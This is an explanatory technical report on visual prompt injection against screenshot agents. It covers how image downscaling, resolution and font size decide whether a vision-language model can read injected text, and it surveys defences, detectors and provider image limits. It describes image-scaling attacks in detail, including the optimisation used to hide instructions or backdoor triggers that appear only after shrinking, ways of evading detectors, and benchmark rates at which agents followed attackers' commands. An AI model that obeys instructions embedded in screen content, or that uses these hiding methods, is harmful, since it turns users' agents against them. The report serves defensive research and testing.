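# How screenshot downscaling, resolution and font legibility affect visual prompt injection

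## Screenshot agents, visual prompt injection and attack success rate

Visual prompt injection is an attack on AI systems that act based on images. An attacker places instructions in content the system will process, such as an advertisement on a web page, so that the system follows them instead of, or alongside, its user's request. The usual target is a screenshot agent, a program that operates a browser or desktop using images of the screen. The agent's vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text or actions, uses each screenshot to choose the next click or keystroke. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted.

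The software around a model often shrinks screenshots to fit the provider's image size limits, and small text loses the most legibility. Attackers' instructions are usually text, so image size can determine whether the model can read them. A tester who overlooks this can conclude that the model resisted an attack when it could not read the instructions.

### The agent loop

A screenshot agent repeats one cycle until the task is finished. The harness, the software around the model, captures the screen, shrinks the image if necessary, and sends it to the model with the user's request and a record of earlier steps. The model responds with an action, such as a click at a certain point. The harness turns that action into a real mouse or keyboard event, then captures the updated screen. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, its documentation for desktop control with Claude, calls this cycle the agent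 loop, and OpenAI's developer guide describes the same process.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, write the loop as three functions: a model *M*, a parser *P* that turns the model's text into an action, and an environment *T* that the action changes. With screenshot *I*ₜ at step *t*, user task *b* and history *h*ₜ, and leaving out the attacker's contribution,

*y*ₜ = *M*(*I*ₜ, *b*, *h*ₜ),  *a*ₜ = *P*(*y*ₜ),  *E*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*E*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

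where *y*ₜ is the model's output, *a*ₜ the action and *E*ₜ the state of the computer. Resizing has no symbol of its own here. It needs one for present purposes: if *S*ₜ is the screen as captured and *R* stands for every resizing step by browser, harness and provider, then *I*ₜ = *R*(*S*ₜ). That result is the delivered image, the only version of the screen the model ever gets.

Resizing also affects click accuracy, because the model gives click positions in the pixels of the image it received. A harness that halved the screenshot's width and height must double the coordinates before it clicks. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) names a mismatch between the image's scale and the screen's as the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolution. Developers therefore have a reason to consider screenshot size even apart from attacks.

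### How a stranger's text gets into the picture

A screenshot captures everything on the screen, and on most websites some of that comes from third parties. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases on replicas of five platforms. It puts the payload (the text of the injected instruction) in pop-up advertisements on the Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News replicas, in Messenger chats, and in emails. An attacker can do this without breaking into anything, since anyone can send an email or run a shop page. A person watching would usually notice the text, but the scenario assumes that the user has handed over the task and nobody is watching.

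The payload can look harmless. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used pop-ups that resemble ordinary sign-in notices or security checks. The harmful part, the address behind the button, is in the page's code and never appears in the screenshot.

A model can comply with an attacker's text in a screenshot because it has to work out for itself whether that text or the user's typed request carries authority. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes follows commands on webpages or in images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. OpenAI tells developers to treat screen content as untrusted.

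### Reading pixels and reading the page

An agent can read a web page without a screenshot. The browser uses the page's code (HTML) to build an accessibility tree, a structured list of headings, links and buttons that screen readers for blind users also rely on. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, Claude can request this tree or the page's plain text and click on an element by its reference number. It falls back to screenshots for things the tree does not describe, such as graphics drawn on a canvas.

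By this route, a sentence in tiny type and the same sentence in a headline arrive as identical characters, so font size, contrast and screen resolution have no effect. All three matter for screenshot agents, which *SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting these attacks, defines as working solely from rendered screenshots.

Many agents combine screenshots with text from the page, which makes comparisons harder. The browser agents that Zhang and colleagues tested receive a screenshot plus an indexed list of the page's interactive elements. In *VPI-Bench* the payload appears both on screen and in the HTML, so a browser agent may pick it up without using the screenshot. Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed the malicious task in 31.7% of the Amazon cases when it controlled a desktop through screenshots, and in 100% when it ran inside a browser agent.

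The screenshot may not explain the difference, because the desktop setup also included Anthropic's own defenses, to which Cao and colleagues attribute the gap, and the two kinds of agent ran on different sets of test cases. On Messenger the order reversed, with attack success rates of 46.2% for the desktop agent and 16.7% for the browser agent. Legibility, meaning whether the model can transcribe the text from the delivered image, may have affected these rates, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell how much.

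### Four steps behind one percentage

For a written payload to succeed, four things have to happen. The payload must be in a delivered image at some point in the run. It must be legible there. The model must treat it as an instruction to follow and not merely as words on a page. And the agent must then complete the action. Over a set of test runs,

ASR = P(delivered) × P(legible | delivered) × P(followed | legible) × P(completed | followed).

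The multiplication is exact even if the steps are not independent. The denominator of each factor is the number of runs that passed the previous step, so the intermediate counts cancel and leave completed runs divided by all runs.

An attack success rate (ASR) cannot exceed the success rate of any step the attack depends on. If a model can read the payload in only 20% of test runs, its ASR will be 20% or less even if it has no resistance to injection. In a hypothetical example, two agents always receive the payload and always finish what they start. Agent A can read the payload in 20 of 100 runs and acts on it each time. Agent B reads it in all 100 runs and acts on it in 20. Both have an ASR of 20%. If the attacker enlarges the text until both agents can always read it, A's ASR rises to 100% and B's stays at 20%.

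A run contains many screenshots, and text that is illegible at the first step can become legible at the fifth if the agent scrolls or zooms in. Text can also be partly legible, and a model may act on half a sentence. Some visual attacks don't depend on the model reading text at all. The payload in *AgentHijack* is an image patch of 700 by 500 pixels, optimized against each model to trigger a command without containing any explicit instruction in words. The legibility factor has no clear meaning for such attacks, although the exact pixels still matter. When Liu and colleagues moved one patch away from the position they had trained it for, hits fell from 11 of 12 to 0 of 96.

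That study still shows most clearly how much the later steps can reduce attack success. It covered 600 cases, 120 for each of five models, and recorded success at three points.

| Model | Model produced the attacker's command | Parser accepted it as the target action | Computer's state changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
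| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS repeated the attacker's command every time but never carried it out, mostly because of misplaced clicks and repeated interface actions. It therefore ranks as the most vulnerable model in one column and the safest in another. A low ASR can reflect an agent's poor capability rather than its resistance to injection. Cao and colleagues similarly found that another UI-TARS agent was susceptible to their injections but not capable enough to complete the malicious tasks.

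Studies also define attack success differently. Some count a click on the attacker's pop-up. Cao and colleagues report an attempted rate and a success rate, with three language models voting on each. Zhang and colleagues use server logs and page addresses to separate diversion (the agent reaches the attacker's page), engagement (it interacts with that page) and compromise (it does what the attacker wanted). When the *SnapGuard* detector guarded a screenshot-only agent against their fixed attack pages, diversion was 76.7%, engagement 0% and compromise 24.3%. Compromise could exceed engagement because some attacks were one-click downloads with no page to interact with. A paper could report any of these three figures as the defended agent's attack success rate.

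Nearly all these measures are based on the model's output. The agent carries on with its task whether the text was too small to read or the model read it and dismissed it. The logs sometimes show which happened. In *VPI-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 explicitly recognized the attack in 64.4% of the Booking.com cases, so it had almost certainly read the text. It attempted the malicious task in a further 17.8%. In the remaining 18% or so, it did neither, and either explanation is possible.

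There is decent evidence that the "followed" factor can be small even when the text is legible. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that conventional written instructions in an image reached an ASR of at most 18% on the commercial models it attacked, where the image had to compete with a real, unrelated user request. The paper hypothesizes that current VLMs, which are good at recognizing text, read the words but may treat them as data, perhaps because they learned to follow instructions less from images than from text. Wording also mattered a great deal. In the tests that aimed to trigger a tool call, a different phrasing of the injection raised the average one-shot ASR from 8.7% to 31.7%, and automated refinement then brought it to at least 47% on every commercial model tested. A low ASR with fully legible text therefore depends on the payload as well as the model.

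### What "16 pixels" means

Papers describe small text by its font size in pixels, and there are at least three kinds of pixel the number could refer to. A CSS pixel is the unit in which a web page sets font size. A device pixel is a physical pixel of the screen, and normally of the screenshot too. The device pixel ratio connects them: pub.dev's *devicePixelRatio property*, a programmer's reference page, defines it as the resolution in physical pixels over the resolution in CSS pixels. On a high-density laptop screen the ratio is commonly 2, so 16-pixel text on the page fills 32 pixels in the screenshot. The third kind is the pixel of the delivered image, after resizing:

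delivered size = CSS size × device pixel ratio × (delivered width ÷ screenshot width).

The screenshot's width is itself the browser window's width in CSS pixels times the device pixel ratio. If the harness always shrinks to a fixed width, the ratio cancels, and what remains is

delivered size = CSS size × (delivered width ÷ window width in CSS pixels).

Suppose the harness delivers images 1,280 pixels wide. On a laptop with a window 1,440 CSS pixels wide, 16-pixel text arrives at about 14 pixels. On a 4K monitor with a device pixel ratio of 1, the window is 3,840 CSS pixels wide and the same text arrives at about 5 pixels, which matches Anthropic's example of a 16-pixel checkbox on such a screen. A lowercase "x" in most common fonts is only about half as tall as the font size, so at 5 pixels the model has two or three rows of pixels to tell an "e" from an "o".

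Zooming in the browser also enlarges the text in the delivered image. Can I Use, a reference site on browser features, notes that zooming in makes each CSS pixel cover more device pixels. If the harness sends the screenshot at its captured size, the device pixel ratio no longer cancels out and the laptop text arrives at 32 pixels. Playwright, a browser-automation tool that many harnesses build on, can capture at device scale. The provider may then shrink the image again. Anthropic's earlier interface silently shrank oversized images, while its newest toolset rejects them and leaves developers to resize them.

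A paper could therefore correctly report the laptop text as 16, 32 or 14 pixels, and a reader given only one of those numbers would need the window size, the device pixel ratio and the delivered dimensions to work out the others. Saving the image that the harness sends solves this unless the provider resizes it afterwards, because the researcher then never has the image that the model received.

### Text lost and text revealed

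Downscaling can raise or lower the legibility factor, though lowering it is the more familiar case. A payload that is clear on the full-size page can become unreadable in the downscaled screenshot, so the agent ignores it and the tester records a low ASR. The same page could succeed against an agent with a narrower browser window or a model that accepts larger images.

The opposite case is an image-scaling attack, in which someone builds an image whose content changes when it is downscaled. A person sees a harmless picture at full size, but the downscaled image the model receives contains instructions. Zhang and colleagues list a 2025 demonstration of this kind among attacks that people can hardly perceive, along with one that hid faint text in screenshots processed by the Comet browser. The Comet attack relies on low contrast and does not depend on resizing.

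Downscaling can mislead a tester who checks the full-size screenshot. If it makes the injected text illegible, the tester still sees the text and wrongly credits the model with resisting it. If it reveals hidden text, the tester sees nothing wrong with the image, even though the model receives a readable command.

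## Why shrinking an image erases some text and reveals other text

When a program shrinks an image, each new pixel replaces several old ones. The program computes the new pixel as a weighted sum of nearby original pixels, using weights set by a rule called the resampling kernel. Depending on the kernel, the same thin letter stroke can fade to pale grey, disappear, or stay fully black. An attacker who knows the kernel also knows which original pixels affect the smaller image.

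### Resizing as a weighted sum

Take a single row of *n* pixels that a program shrinks to *n′* pixels. The scaling ratio is β = *n*/*n′*, so a 4:1 reduction has β = 4. For each new pixel *p*, the program finds the matching point *g*(*p*) in the original row, roughly *p* × β, and centres the kernel *w* there. The new value is

*d*ₚ = Σᵤ *w*(*g*(*p*) − *u*) · *s*(*u*),

where *s*(*u*) is the value of original pixel *u*. Each kernel has a width σ, the number of original pixels it covers. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, describe all the common resizing methods with this formula; the methods differ mainly in *w*. Imaging libraries usually shrink the rows first and the columns afterwards, so a single row is enough to see most of what happens to a whole image.

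In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) give the weights that Pillow, a widely used Python imaging library, uses to shrink four pixels to two. The first new pixel is 3/7 of the first original pixel, 3/7 of the second, 1/7 of the third and none of the fourth. If the first original pixel is black (value 0) and the others are white (255), the first new pixel is 4/7 × 255, or about 146, a mid-grey.

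That example uses the bilinear kernel, whose weights fall linearly with distance from the centre. In its basic form it covers two pixels in a row. Nearest neighbour copies the closest pixel. Bicubic covers four pixels with a smooth curve that dips slightly below zero near its ends, which makes edges look crisper. Lanczos has a similar curve that is eight pixels wide in the OpenCV library. Area averaging gives equal weight to every pixel under the kernel, and the kernel's width always equals the ratio β.

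A kernel of fixed width skips pixels at high reduction ratios. In a 4:1 reduction the kernel moves four pixels at a time, so a bilinear kernel two pixels wide ignores two of every four pixels. Anti-aliasing prevents this by widening the kernel in proportion to the ratio β. At 4:1 an anti-aliased bilinear kernel is 2β = 8 pixels wide, so every original pixel contributes to the result.

### The sampling limit

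A smaller image can hold only so much detail, whatever the kernel. The Nyquist–Shannon theorem gives the limit: evenly spaced samples can represent a pattern only if there are at least two of them for each repeat of its finest detail. As a formula,

*f*ₜ ≥ 2 · *f*ₘₐₓ,

where *f*ₜ is the sampling rate and *f*ₘₐₓ the highest frequency in the pattern. After a 4:1 reduction there is one sample for every four original pixels. The finest pattern that can survive therefore repeats every eight pixels, with four dark and four light. The strokes of ordinary screen text are often only one or two pixels wide, and the gaps inside an "e" or an "a" are not much wider.

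Detail too fine for the smaller image to represent can reappear as a false pattern instead of vanishing, an effect called aliasing. Suppose an image has a one-pixel black line every five pixels, at positions 0, 5, 10 and so on, and a program copies every fourth pixel, at 0, 4, 8 and so on. The copied pixels land on a line only at 0, 20, 40 and so on, so the small image shows lines that appear to be 20 original pixels apart, when the real spacing is five. Area averaging turns the same image pale grey with a white pixel in every fifth place, so the false pattern remains at a quarter of the strength.

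### A 4:1 reduction by hand

A vertical black stroke one pixel wide on a white page can fall in any of four positions within the blocks of four pixels that the program works through. Under area averaging, the position makes no difference. One pixel in the block is black and three are white, so the average is 191 out of 255 and the stroke keeps 25% of its contrast. Under nearest neighbour, the stroke keeps its full contrast if it lies on a copied column and disappears if it doesn't. The table gives the arithmetic for these and three other cases.

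| Method at 4:1 | Original pixels used per new pixel, in one row | Contrast left in a one-pixel black stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 100% in one position, none in the other three |
| Bilinear, no anti-aliasing (OpenCV) | 2 | 50% in two positions, none in the other two |
| Bicubic, no anti-aliasing (OpenCV) | 4 | Somewhat over half in two positions, none in the other two |
| Area averaging | 4 | 25% in every position |
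| Bilinear with anti-aliasing (Pillow) | 8 | 25% in total, split between two neighbouring pixels as 22% and 3% or as 16% and 9% |

Averaged over the four positions, roughly a quarter of the contrast remains in every case. The narrow kernels keep the parts of a letter that happen to fall in the right positions at full strength and drop the rest, while the wide kernels keep every stroke but make them all faint.

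With narrow kernels, whether text stays legible depends on its exact position in the screenshot. Scrolling the page by one pixel can move a thin horizontal stroke onto or off the copied rows. Someone testing a screenshot agent could find a payload in small type half readable in one screenshot and gone in the next, with the same font, page and model.

The final contrast also depends on the starting contrast. Under area averaging, black text on white drops to 25% contrast, and grey text that starts at 40% drops to 10%. Thick strokes keep much more of their contrast. A five-pixel stroke always covers at least three of the four pixels in some block, so its darkest part keeps at least 75% of its contrast under area averaging. Nearest neighbour always copies at least one of the stroke's pixels.

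Shrinking an image can make strokes faint, but it can also do worse and remove the difference between strokes and gaps. When both are one pixel wide, area averaging mixes them into an even 50% grey, while nearest neighbour gives solid black or solid white, depending on whether the copied columns fall on strokes or gaps. Enlarging the small image afterwards can't restore the difference.

### One pixel in sixteen

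A 4:1 reduction shrinks both the width and the height, so each new pixel replaces a 4 × 4 block of original pixels. Nearest neighbour copies one of those sixteen pixels and discards the rest. An attacker can therefore determine every pixel of the output by changing 6.25% of the original pixels, and the other 93.75% can show anything.

Researchers first exploited this against image classifiers, models that label pictures and usually accept only one small input size, such as 224 × 224 pixels. In *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), Xiao, Li and colleagues illustrated the idea with a 4 × 4 image shrunk to 2 × 2 by nearest neighbour, which discards three quarters of the pixels. They built pictures of sheep that turned into a wolf or a cat when shrunk to the classifier's input size.

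Two years later Xiao and colleagues automated the construction by stating it as an optimisation problem. Let *S* be the harmless source image, *T* the small target image the attacker wants the model to receive, and Δ the change the attacker makes to *S*. The attacker looks for

min ‖Δ‖₂²  subject to  ‖scale(*S* + Δ) − *T*‖∞ ≤ ε,

with every pixel of *S* + Δ kept between 0 and 255. The quantity to minimise is the sum of the squared pixel changes, a rough stand-in for how noticeable they are. The constraint allows no pixel of the downscaled image to differ from the target by more than a small tolerance ε. Because resizing is a weighted sum, scale(*A*) is just a product of matrices, *L* · *A* · *R*, whose entries depend only on the kernel and the two image sizes. That makes the problem a quadratic program, a type that standard software solves, and Xiao and colleagues made it cheaper still by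 solving one column or row at a time.

Suppose one output pixel has to change by an amount *t*, and the original pixels contribute to it with weights *w*ᵢ. Ignoring the tolerance and the limits on pixel values, the solution with the smallest sum of squared changes alters each original pixel by *t* · *w*ᵢ / Σ*w*ⱼ², and that sum is *t*² / Σ*w*ⱼ². Nearest neighbour uses a single original pixel with weight 1, so that pixel changes by *t* and the sum is *t*². Area averaging at 4:1 uses sixteen pixels with weights of 1/16, so every pixel in the block changes by the full *t* and the sum is 16*t*². The smallest change that works against area averaging therefore amounts to painting an enlarged copy of the hidden picture over the visible one, where anybody can see it.

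The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the exact output size, but nothing about the model, its training data or its weights. In the 2019 experiments, Xiao and colleagues inferred both for four commercial image-recognition services by submitting at most 150 test images and checking the labels returned. They then hid an image of a sheep in each of 935 unrelated pictures. Three services labelled all the pictures sheep or goat with the highest confidence. The fourth, Microsoft's Azure, tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

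### Kernels too narrow for the ratio

Quiring and colleagues traced the vulnerability to the combination of a large scaling ratio and a narrow kernel. The share *r* of original pixels that influence the output is at most

*r* ≤ (σₕ · σᵥ) / (βₕ · βᵥ),

where the subscripts stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. For nearest neighbour at 4:1 the bound is 1/16. The share shrinks with the square of the ratio, so an attacker can make the job easier by supplying a larger image. A value above 1 means that the kernels overlap and that some pixels count more than once.

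The kernel width depends on the library as well as on the method's name. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries and found these widths:

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6β |
| Area averaging | β | β | β |

Pillow stretches all its kernels except nearest neighbour, so its bilinear setting applies anti-aliasing, while OpenCV's does not. Whole-number ratios make the difference larger. When the ratio is odd, such as 3 or 5, OpenCV's bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels land exactly on one original pixel and give its neighbours a weight of zero, so they behave like nearest neighbour. In the TensorFlow version that Quiring and colleagues examined, any whole-number ratio had this effect. Shrinking a 4K screenshot from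 3,840 to 1,280 pixels wide gives a ratio of exactly 3, so a harness that did this with OpenCV's bilinear setting would use only one pixel in nine, which harms small text even when there is no attacker.

The experiments fit the theory well. Quiring and colleagues made attack images from 600 photographs at scaling ratios between 2 and 10 and ran them through a standard classifier. Nearly all were classified as the hidden target regardless of library, except with Pillow's bilinear method, where 87% were. Hiding the change from people was much harder. In a study with 36 participants, most attack images for OpenCV and TensorFlow went unnoticed once the ratio passed 5, but participants spotted the hidden picture every time for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

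Anti-aliasing alone has a large effect. In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) hid 1,000 pictures of 299 × 299 pixels inside 1,000 pictures of 2,000 × 2,000 pixels. With TensorFlow's default settings, a classifier that used the 299-pixel size recognised the hidden picture 86.6% of the time, about its normal accuracy on unaltered images. With anti-aliasing on, it recognised the hidden picture 0.3% of the time and the large one 82.1% of the time. Anti-aliasing also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about two percentage points, which Lohn attributes to blur, and made resizing large images much slower.

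Lohn also ran the same images through a second classifier with a 224-pixel input. It never identified the hidden pictures, which were built for a different input size, but its accuracy on the visible ones fell from 71.3% to 34.3% because scattered pieces of the hidden pictures ended up in the downscaled images.

These results suggest that the classical attack works better through files a user uploads than through pictures on web pages. An uploaded file can be very large, which gives the attacker a high downscaling ratio, and its starting grid is known. Screenshot ratios are modest, at 3 for the 4K example and 2.25 for a high-density laptop screen captured at 2,880 pixels and delivered at 1,280. The harness also shrinks the whole screenshot at once, so the attacker would have to predict where on the screen the picture will land. Under nearest neighbour, an error of one pixel would miss every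 copied position.

The browser can also do some of the shrinking. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues displayed an attack image in mainstream browsers at less than its original size and concluded that browsers were vulnerable. When the browser shrinks the image, the hidden content appears on the user's screen as well as in the model's input, but this doesn't help if the user has left the agent to work alone.

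White pages are also an obstacle for attackers. Xiao and colleagues note that the worst case is a fully white source image with a fully black target, because people notice the dark dots. Black text hidden in the blank part of a web page comes close to that case. A busy or dark photograph hides the dots better.

### Hidden training data

By 2020, image-scaling attacks had also become a way to tamper with classifiers' training data. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) combined them with a backdoor, a small pattern that an attacker plants in training images so that the model later gives a chosen label to any image containing it. A backdoor's usual weakness is that a person inspecting the training images can see the pattern. Quiring and Rieck used a black square that appeared only when the image was reduced from 256 pixels to 32. When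 they altered 5% of the training data, the backdoor worked almost every time, and hiding the square did not make it less effective.

In all this work, the hidden content was a picture, and success meant a wrong label. Later projects, including *Chameleon* (2025) and the attack tool Anamorpher, instead hide written instructions for vision-language models. Text is harder to hide because the model must be able to make out the letters in the delivered image, while a wolf is still recognizable with some pixels wrong.

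### Preventing the attack

The simplest defence is not to resize at all. Xiao and colleagues considered accepting only images that already match the model's input size, but judged this impractical for internet services, where users upload pictures of many shapes. It is more practical for screenshot agents, because the harness often controls the size of the screen it captures. If the virtual display already has the dimensions the model accepts, an attacker has no shrinking step to exploit after capture.

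Where shrinking is unavoidable, Quiring and colleagues recommend area averaging, provided that weighting pixels evenly doesn't harm later steps. They tested it against two attacks, one that spread small changes across every pixel in a block and one that changed as few pixels as possible. Both attacks always produced the target image after shrinking, but neither ever hid it in the full-size image. The second attack had to alter about half the pixels in most images, and never fewer than 28%. Both attacks still failed to hide the target when the researchers chose the most favourable source picture for each one.

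They also attacked Pillow's wider kernels. To keep the changes invisible, they let only two pixels change freely and held the others nearly fixed. The attack succeeded in none of the bilinear cases and 0.83% of the bicubic ones.

With area averaging, however, the altered pixels still affect the result, and the classifier did not always recover the original picture's label. Quiring and colleagues therefore designed a repair step to run before any resizing method. It replaces each pixel the method will use with the median of the neighbouring pixels the method will not use. No attack image worked after this repair, and the classifier recovered the original label in 99.6% to 100% of cases. A faster version, which picks a random neighbour instead of the median, recovered it in 88% to 98%.

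An attacker who knows about the median filter has to change a large share of the pixels in each window to defeat it. The filter worked until the attacker could alter about 40% of them, and the changes left visible traces at 20%. Both the filter and area averaging are slower than nearest neighbour, but they were almost ten times faster than one pass through the classifier, so the delay would be negligible compared with a call to a large model.

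It is less clear how far this carries over to text. Replacing a pixel with the median of its surroundings removes isolated dots well, but a one-pixel stroke on a white page looks much like a row of isolated dots, so the filter could erase legitimate small print along with an attack. Quiring and colleagues measured how the filter affected accuracy on photographs of objects and found almost no loss.

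These defences all address content in a sparse set of pixels. They do little against a picture whose broad light and dark areas form the letters. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), attacks using such generated images succeeded 67% of the time after area resampling and 68% without any defence.

### Detecting the attack

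Prevention removes the hidden content but doesn't reveal that an attack took place. A detector flags the image, which helps an operator trace an attacker or clean a dataset. Xiao and colleagues proposed the first detectors in 2019. These shrink the image and compare the smaller version with the original, using either the distribution of brightness or the spatial spread of pixel values. Quiring and Rieck found that neither method could spot a hidden backdoor, because a small square barely changes the statistics of a whole image.

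Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020) reported in *Decamouflage* that their system detected attacks with 99.9% accuracy when they knew the attack method and 99.8% when they didn't. The system combined three tests: shrinking and re-enlarging the image to see whether the content changed, applying a filter that brings out altered pixels, and counting bright points in the image's frequency spectrum, a map of how much fine and coarse repetition it contains.

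*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) is the most thorough comparison. It tested 19 detector variants on 585 attack images for each combination of library and resizing method, with 585 ordinary photographs as controls. Each detector was tuned to a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Kim and colleagues' frequency test scored 50%, no better than guessing, and their filter test scored between 61% and 87%, depending on the settings. Shrinking and re-enlarging the image scored 98.5% with a suitable measure of similarity.

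The frequency test failed because it counted bright points anywhere in the spectrum, and ordinary photographs can have them too, for example when they show a car's radiator grille. Quiring and colleagues used the fact that the attack has to alter pixels on a regular grid, whose spacing follows from the original and final sizes. A defender who knows both sizes can calculate where the bright points must appear and look only there. The team's two detectors based on this idea scored 100% and 99.9% when the attacker replaced the whole picture. A detector that repaired the suspect pixels with the median filter and compared the result with the original scored 99.8%.

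Small changes were harder to detect. When the attack added only a 225-pixel square to an image that would shrink to 224 × 224, the best detector scored 89.8%. Three others scored between 76% and 81%, and the remaining fifteen were close to chance. Hidden text in one corner of a screenshot is more like this case than like a replaced picture, so these lower scores are probably more relevant to visual prompt injection.

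The frequency detectors also became unreliable against attackers who knew about them. Damping the telltale points cut one detector's accuracy from 99.9% to 63.1% for whole-picture attacks, though the attack's success rate also fell, to 83.7%. For the small square, damping cut accuracy to 48.5% and barely reduced the attack's success.

Quiring and colleagues conclude that detectors that compare pixels directly are robust, and recommend combining them with frequency detectors. They have less evidence for that robustness than for the frequency detectors' weakness. They rely on earlier attacks against the median filter and on the argument that enlarging an image can't hide anything, and their 2023 paper includes no new attack on the pixel-comparing detectors. They also acknowledge that the versions designed for small changes, which check an image patch by patch, might miss an attack spread across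 several patches.

All of these tests used photographs. Screenshots contain regular patterns, such as lines of text, table borders and icon grids, and some of these could produce bright points where a frequency detector checks for an attack. Frequency detectors also need the image's final size. A harness developer knows the size after the harness's own resizing step, but if the provider shrinks the image again, the developer also has to know the provider's limits.

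## Image limits and zoom functions documented by model providers

Model providers limit the size of the images their models accept, and these limits determine how much of a screenshot's detail can reach the model. The limits vary so widely that 12-pixel text on a 4K monitor arrives at about 4 pixels under some settings and at the full 12 under others. The default can also change with a new model version, so an unchanged harness may start to deliver larger or smaller text.

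### Limits for Claude models

VLMs process an image in small squares called patches. In Claude models a patch measures 28 × 28 pixels. Anthropic calls it a visual token and charges for each one, so an image of width *w* and height *h* costs

⌈*w*/28⌉ × ⌈*h*/28⌉ visual tokens,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, its documentation on image inputs, Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 visual tokens. All other Claude models accept up to 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens.

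For most screenshots, the token limit takes effect before the edge limit. A 1,920 × 1,080 screenshot uses 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens, so the older models receive it at 1,456 × 819. A developer who considered only the edge limit would expect 1,568 × 882. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, this mistake puts every coordinate noticeably off target. An image can shrink even if both sides are under the edge limit, as when a scanned page of 1,075 × 1,520 pixels becomes 924 × 1,307.

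In its May 2026 guide, Anthropic gave the limits as 1.15 megapixels for the Claude 4.6 family and 3.75 megapixels for Opus 4.7, with the same edge limits as now. The 1.15-megapixel rule is slightly stricter than the token rule and reduces the 1080p screenshot to 1,429 × 804 pixels.

In that guide, Anthropic advised staying below the maximum. It recommended 1,280 × 720, about 80% of the pixel budget, as a starting point for the 4.6 family, and 1080p for Opus 4.7. It warned against going below 960 × 540 because small interface elements lose too much detail.

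Screenshots in long runs are subject to a stricter size limit, because the harness usually resends earlier screenshots with each request and the API lowers the maximum image size once a request contains more than 20 images. Anthropic tells developers of computer-use agents to keep both sides within 2,000 pixels, although its general image documentation gives 3,000. Deleting old screenshots would avoid the limit, but with Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and some other recent models it also invalidates reasoning that the model produced after the deleted screenshot. Anthropic therefore recommends smaller screenshots for these models. As a result, an agent on a long task may never receive an image wider than 2,000 pixels, even though its model accepts 2,576.

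### Limits for GPT, Gemini and Nova models

OpenAI divides images into patches of 32 × 32 pixels and lets the developer choose a level of detail. For GPT-6 Astra, "original" detail, the default, keeps the screenshot at full size unless one side exceeds 65,535 pixels. "High" shrinks it to at most 2,500 patches, or about 2.6 megapixels, and "low" fits it into 512 × 512 pixels. OpenAI rejects any image that still needs more than 30,000 patches after resizing. At "original" detail, a 4K screenshot needs 8,160 patches, while an 8K screenshot needs 32,400 and would be rejected.

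The default detail level has changed between models. GPT-5.4 treats an unspecified level as "high", which limits images to 2,500 patches and 2,048 pixels on the longer side. GPT-5.5 treats it as "original", which allows 10,000 patches and 6,000 pixels. A harness that never sets the level would therefore deliver a 4K screenshot at 2,048 × 1,152 to GPT-5.4 and at full size to GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 then followed more injected instructions, this might be because it could read more of them.

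OpenAI shrinks screenshots much further for older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. At default or high detail, it fits the image into a 2,048-pixel square and then reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels, so 1080p and 4K screenshots both end up at 1,365 × 768.

For computer use, OpenAI recommends the "original" detail setting and advises against "high" and "low". Developers who find full-size screenshots too expensive can shrink them before sending them, and OpenAI reports strong performance at 1,440 × 900 and 1,600 × 900. OpenAI's sizing table doesn't list the GPT-6.2 models, but in its computer-use guide OpenAI sends screenshots to GPT-6.2 Sol at "original" detail.

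According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models allot about 1,120 tokens to each image by default and 2,240 at the "ultra high" setting, which Google recommends for computer use. Google doesn't specify in that document how many pixels a token covers, so these figures alone aren't enough to calculate how large text is when it reaches the model. If each token covers a fixed area, doubling the number of tokens would make letters about 41% taller and wider.

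Resizing can also change an image's shape. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says its Nova models match each image to the closest aspect ratio on a fixed list and rescale it up or down. The list includes 1:2 and 2:3 but not 16:9, the ratio of most monitors. A 16:9 screenshot is closest to 2:1, so its letters would apparently become about an eighth wider relative to their height.

### What happens to 12-pixel text

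The table applies these limits to text with a font size of 12 CSS pixels, which is 12 pixels in the screenshot at a device pixel ratio of 1 and 24 at a ratio of 2. A 4K screen (3,840 × 2,160 device pixels) at a ratio of 2 shows as much of a page as a 1080p screen at a ratio of 1.

| Model and setting | 1080p screen, ratio 1 | 4K screen, ratio 1 | 4K screen, ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 family, 1.15-megapixel limit | 8.9 px | 4.5 px | 8.9 px |
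| Claude 4.7 and later | 12 px | 8.1 px | 16.1 px |
| Claude 4.7 and later, long run at 2,000 px | 12 px | 6.3 px | 12.5 px |
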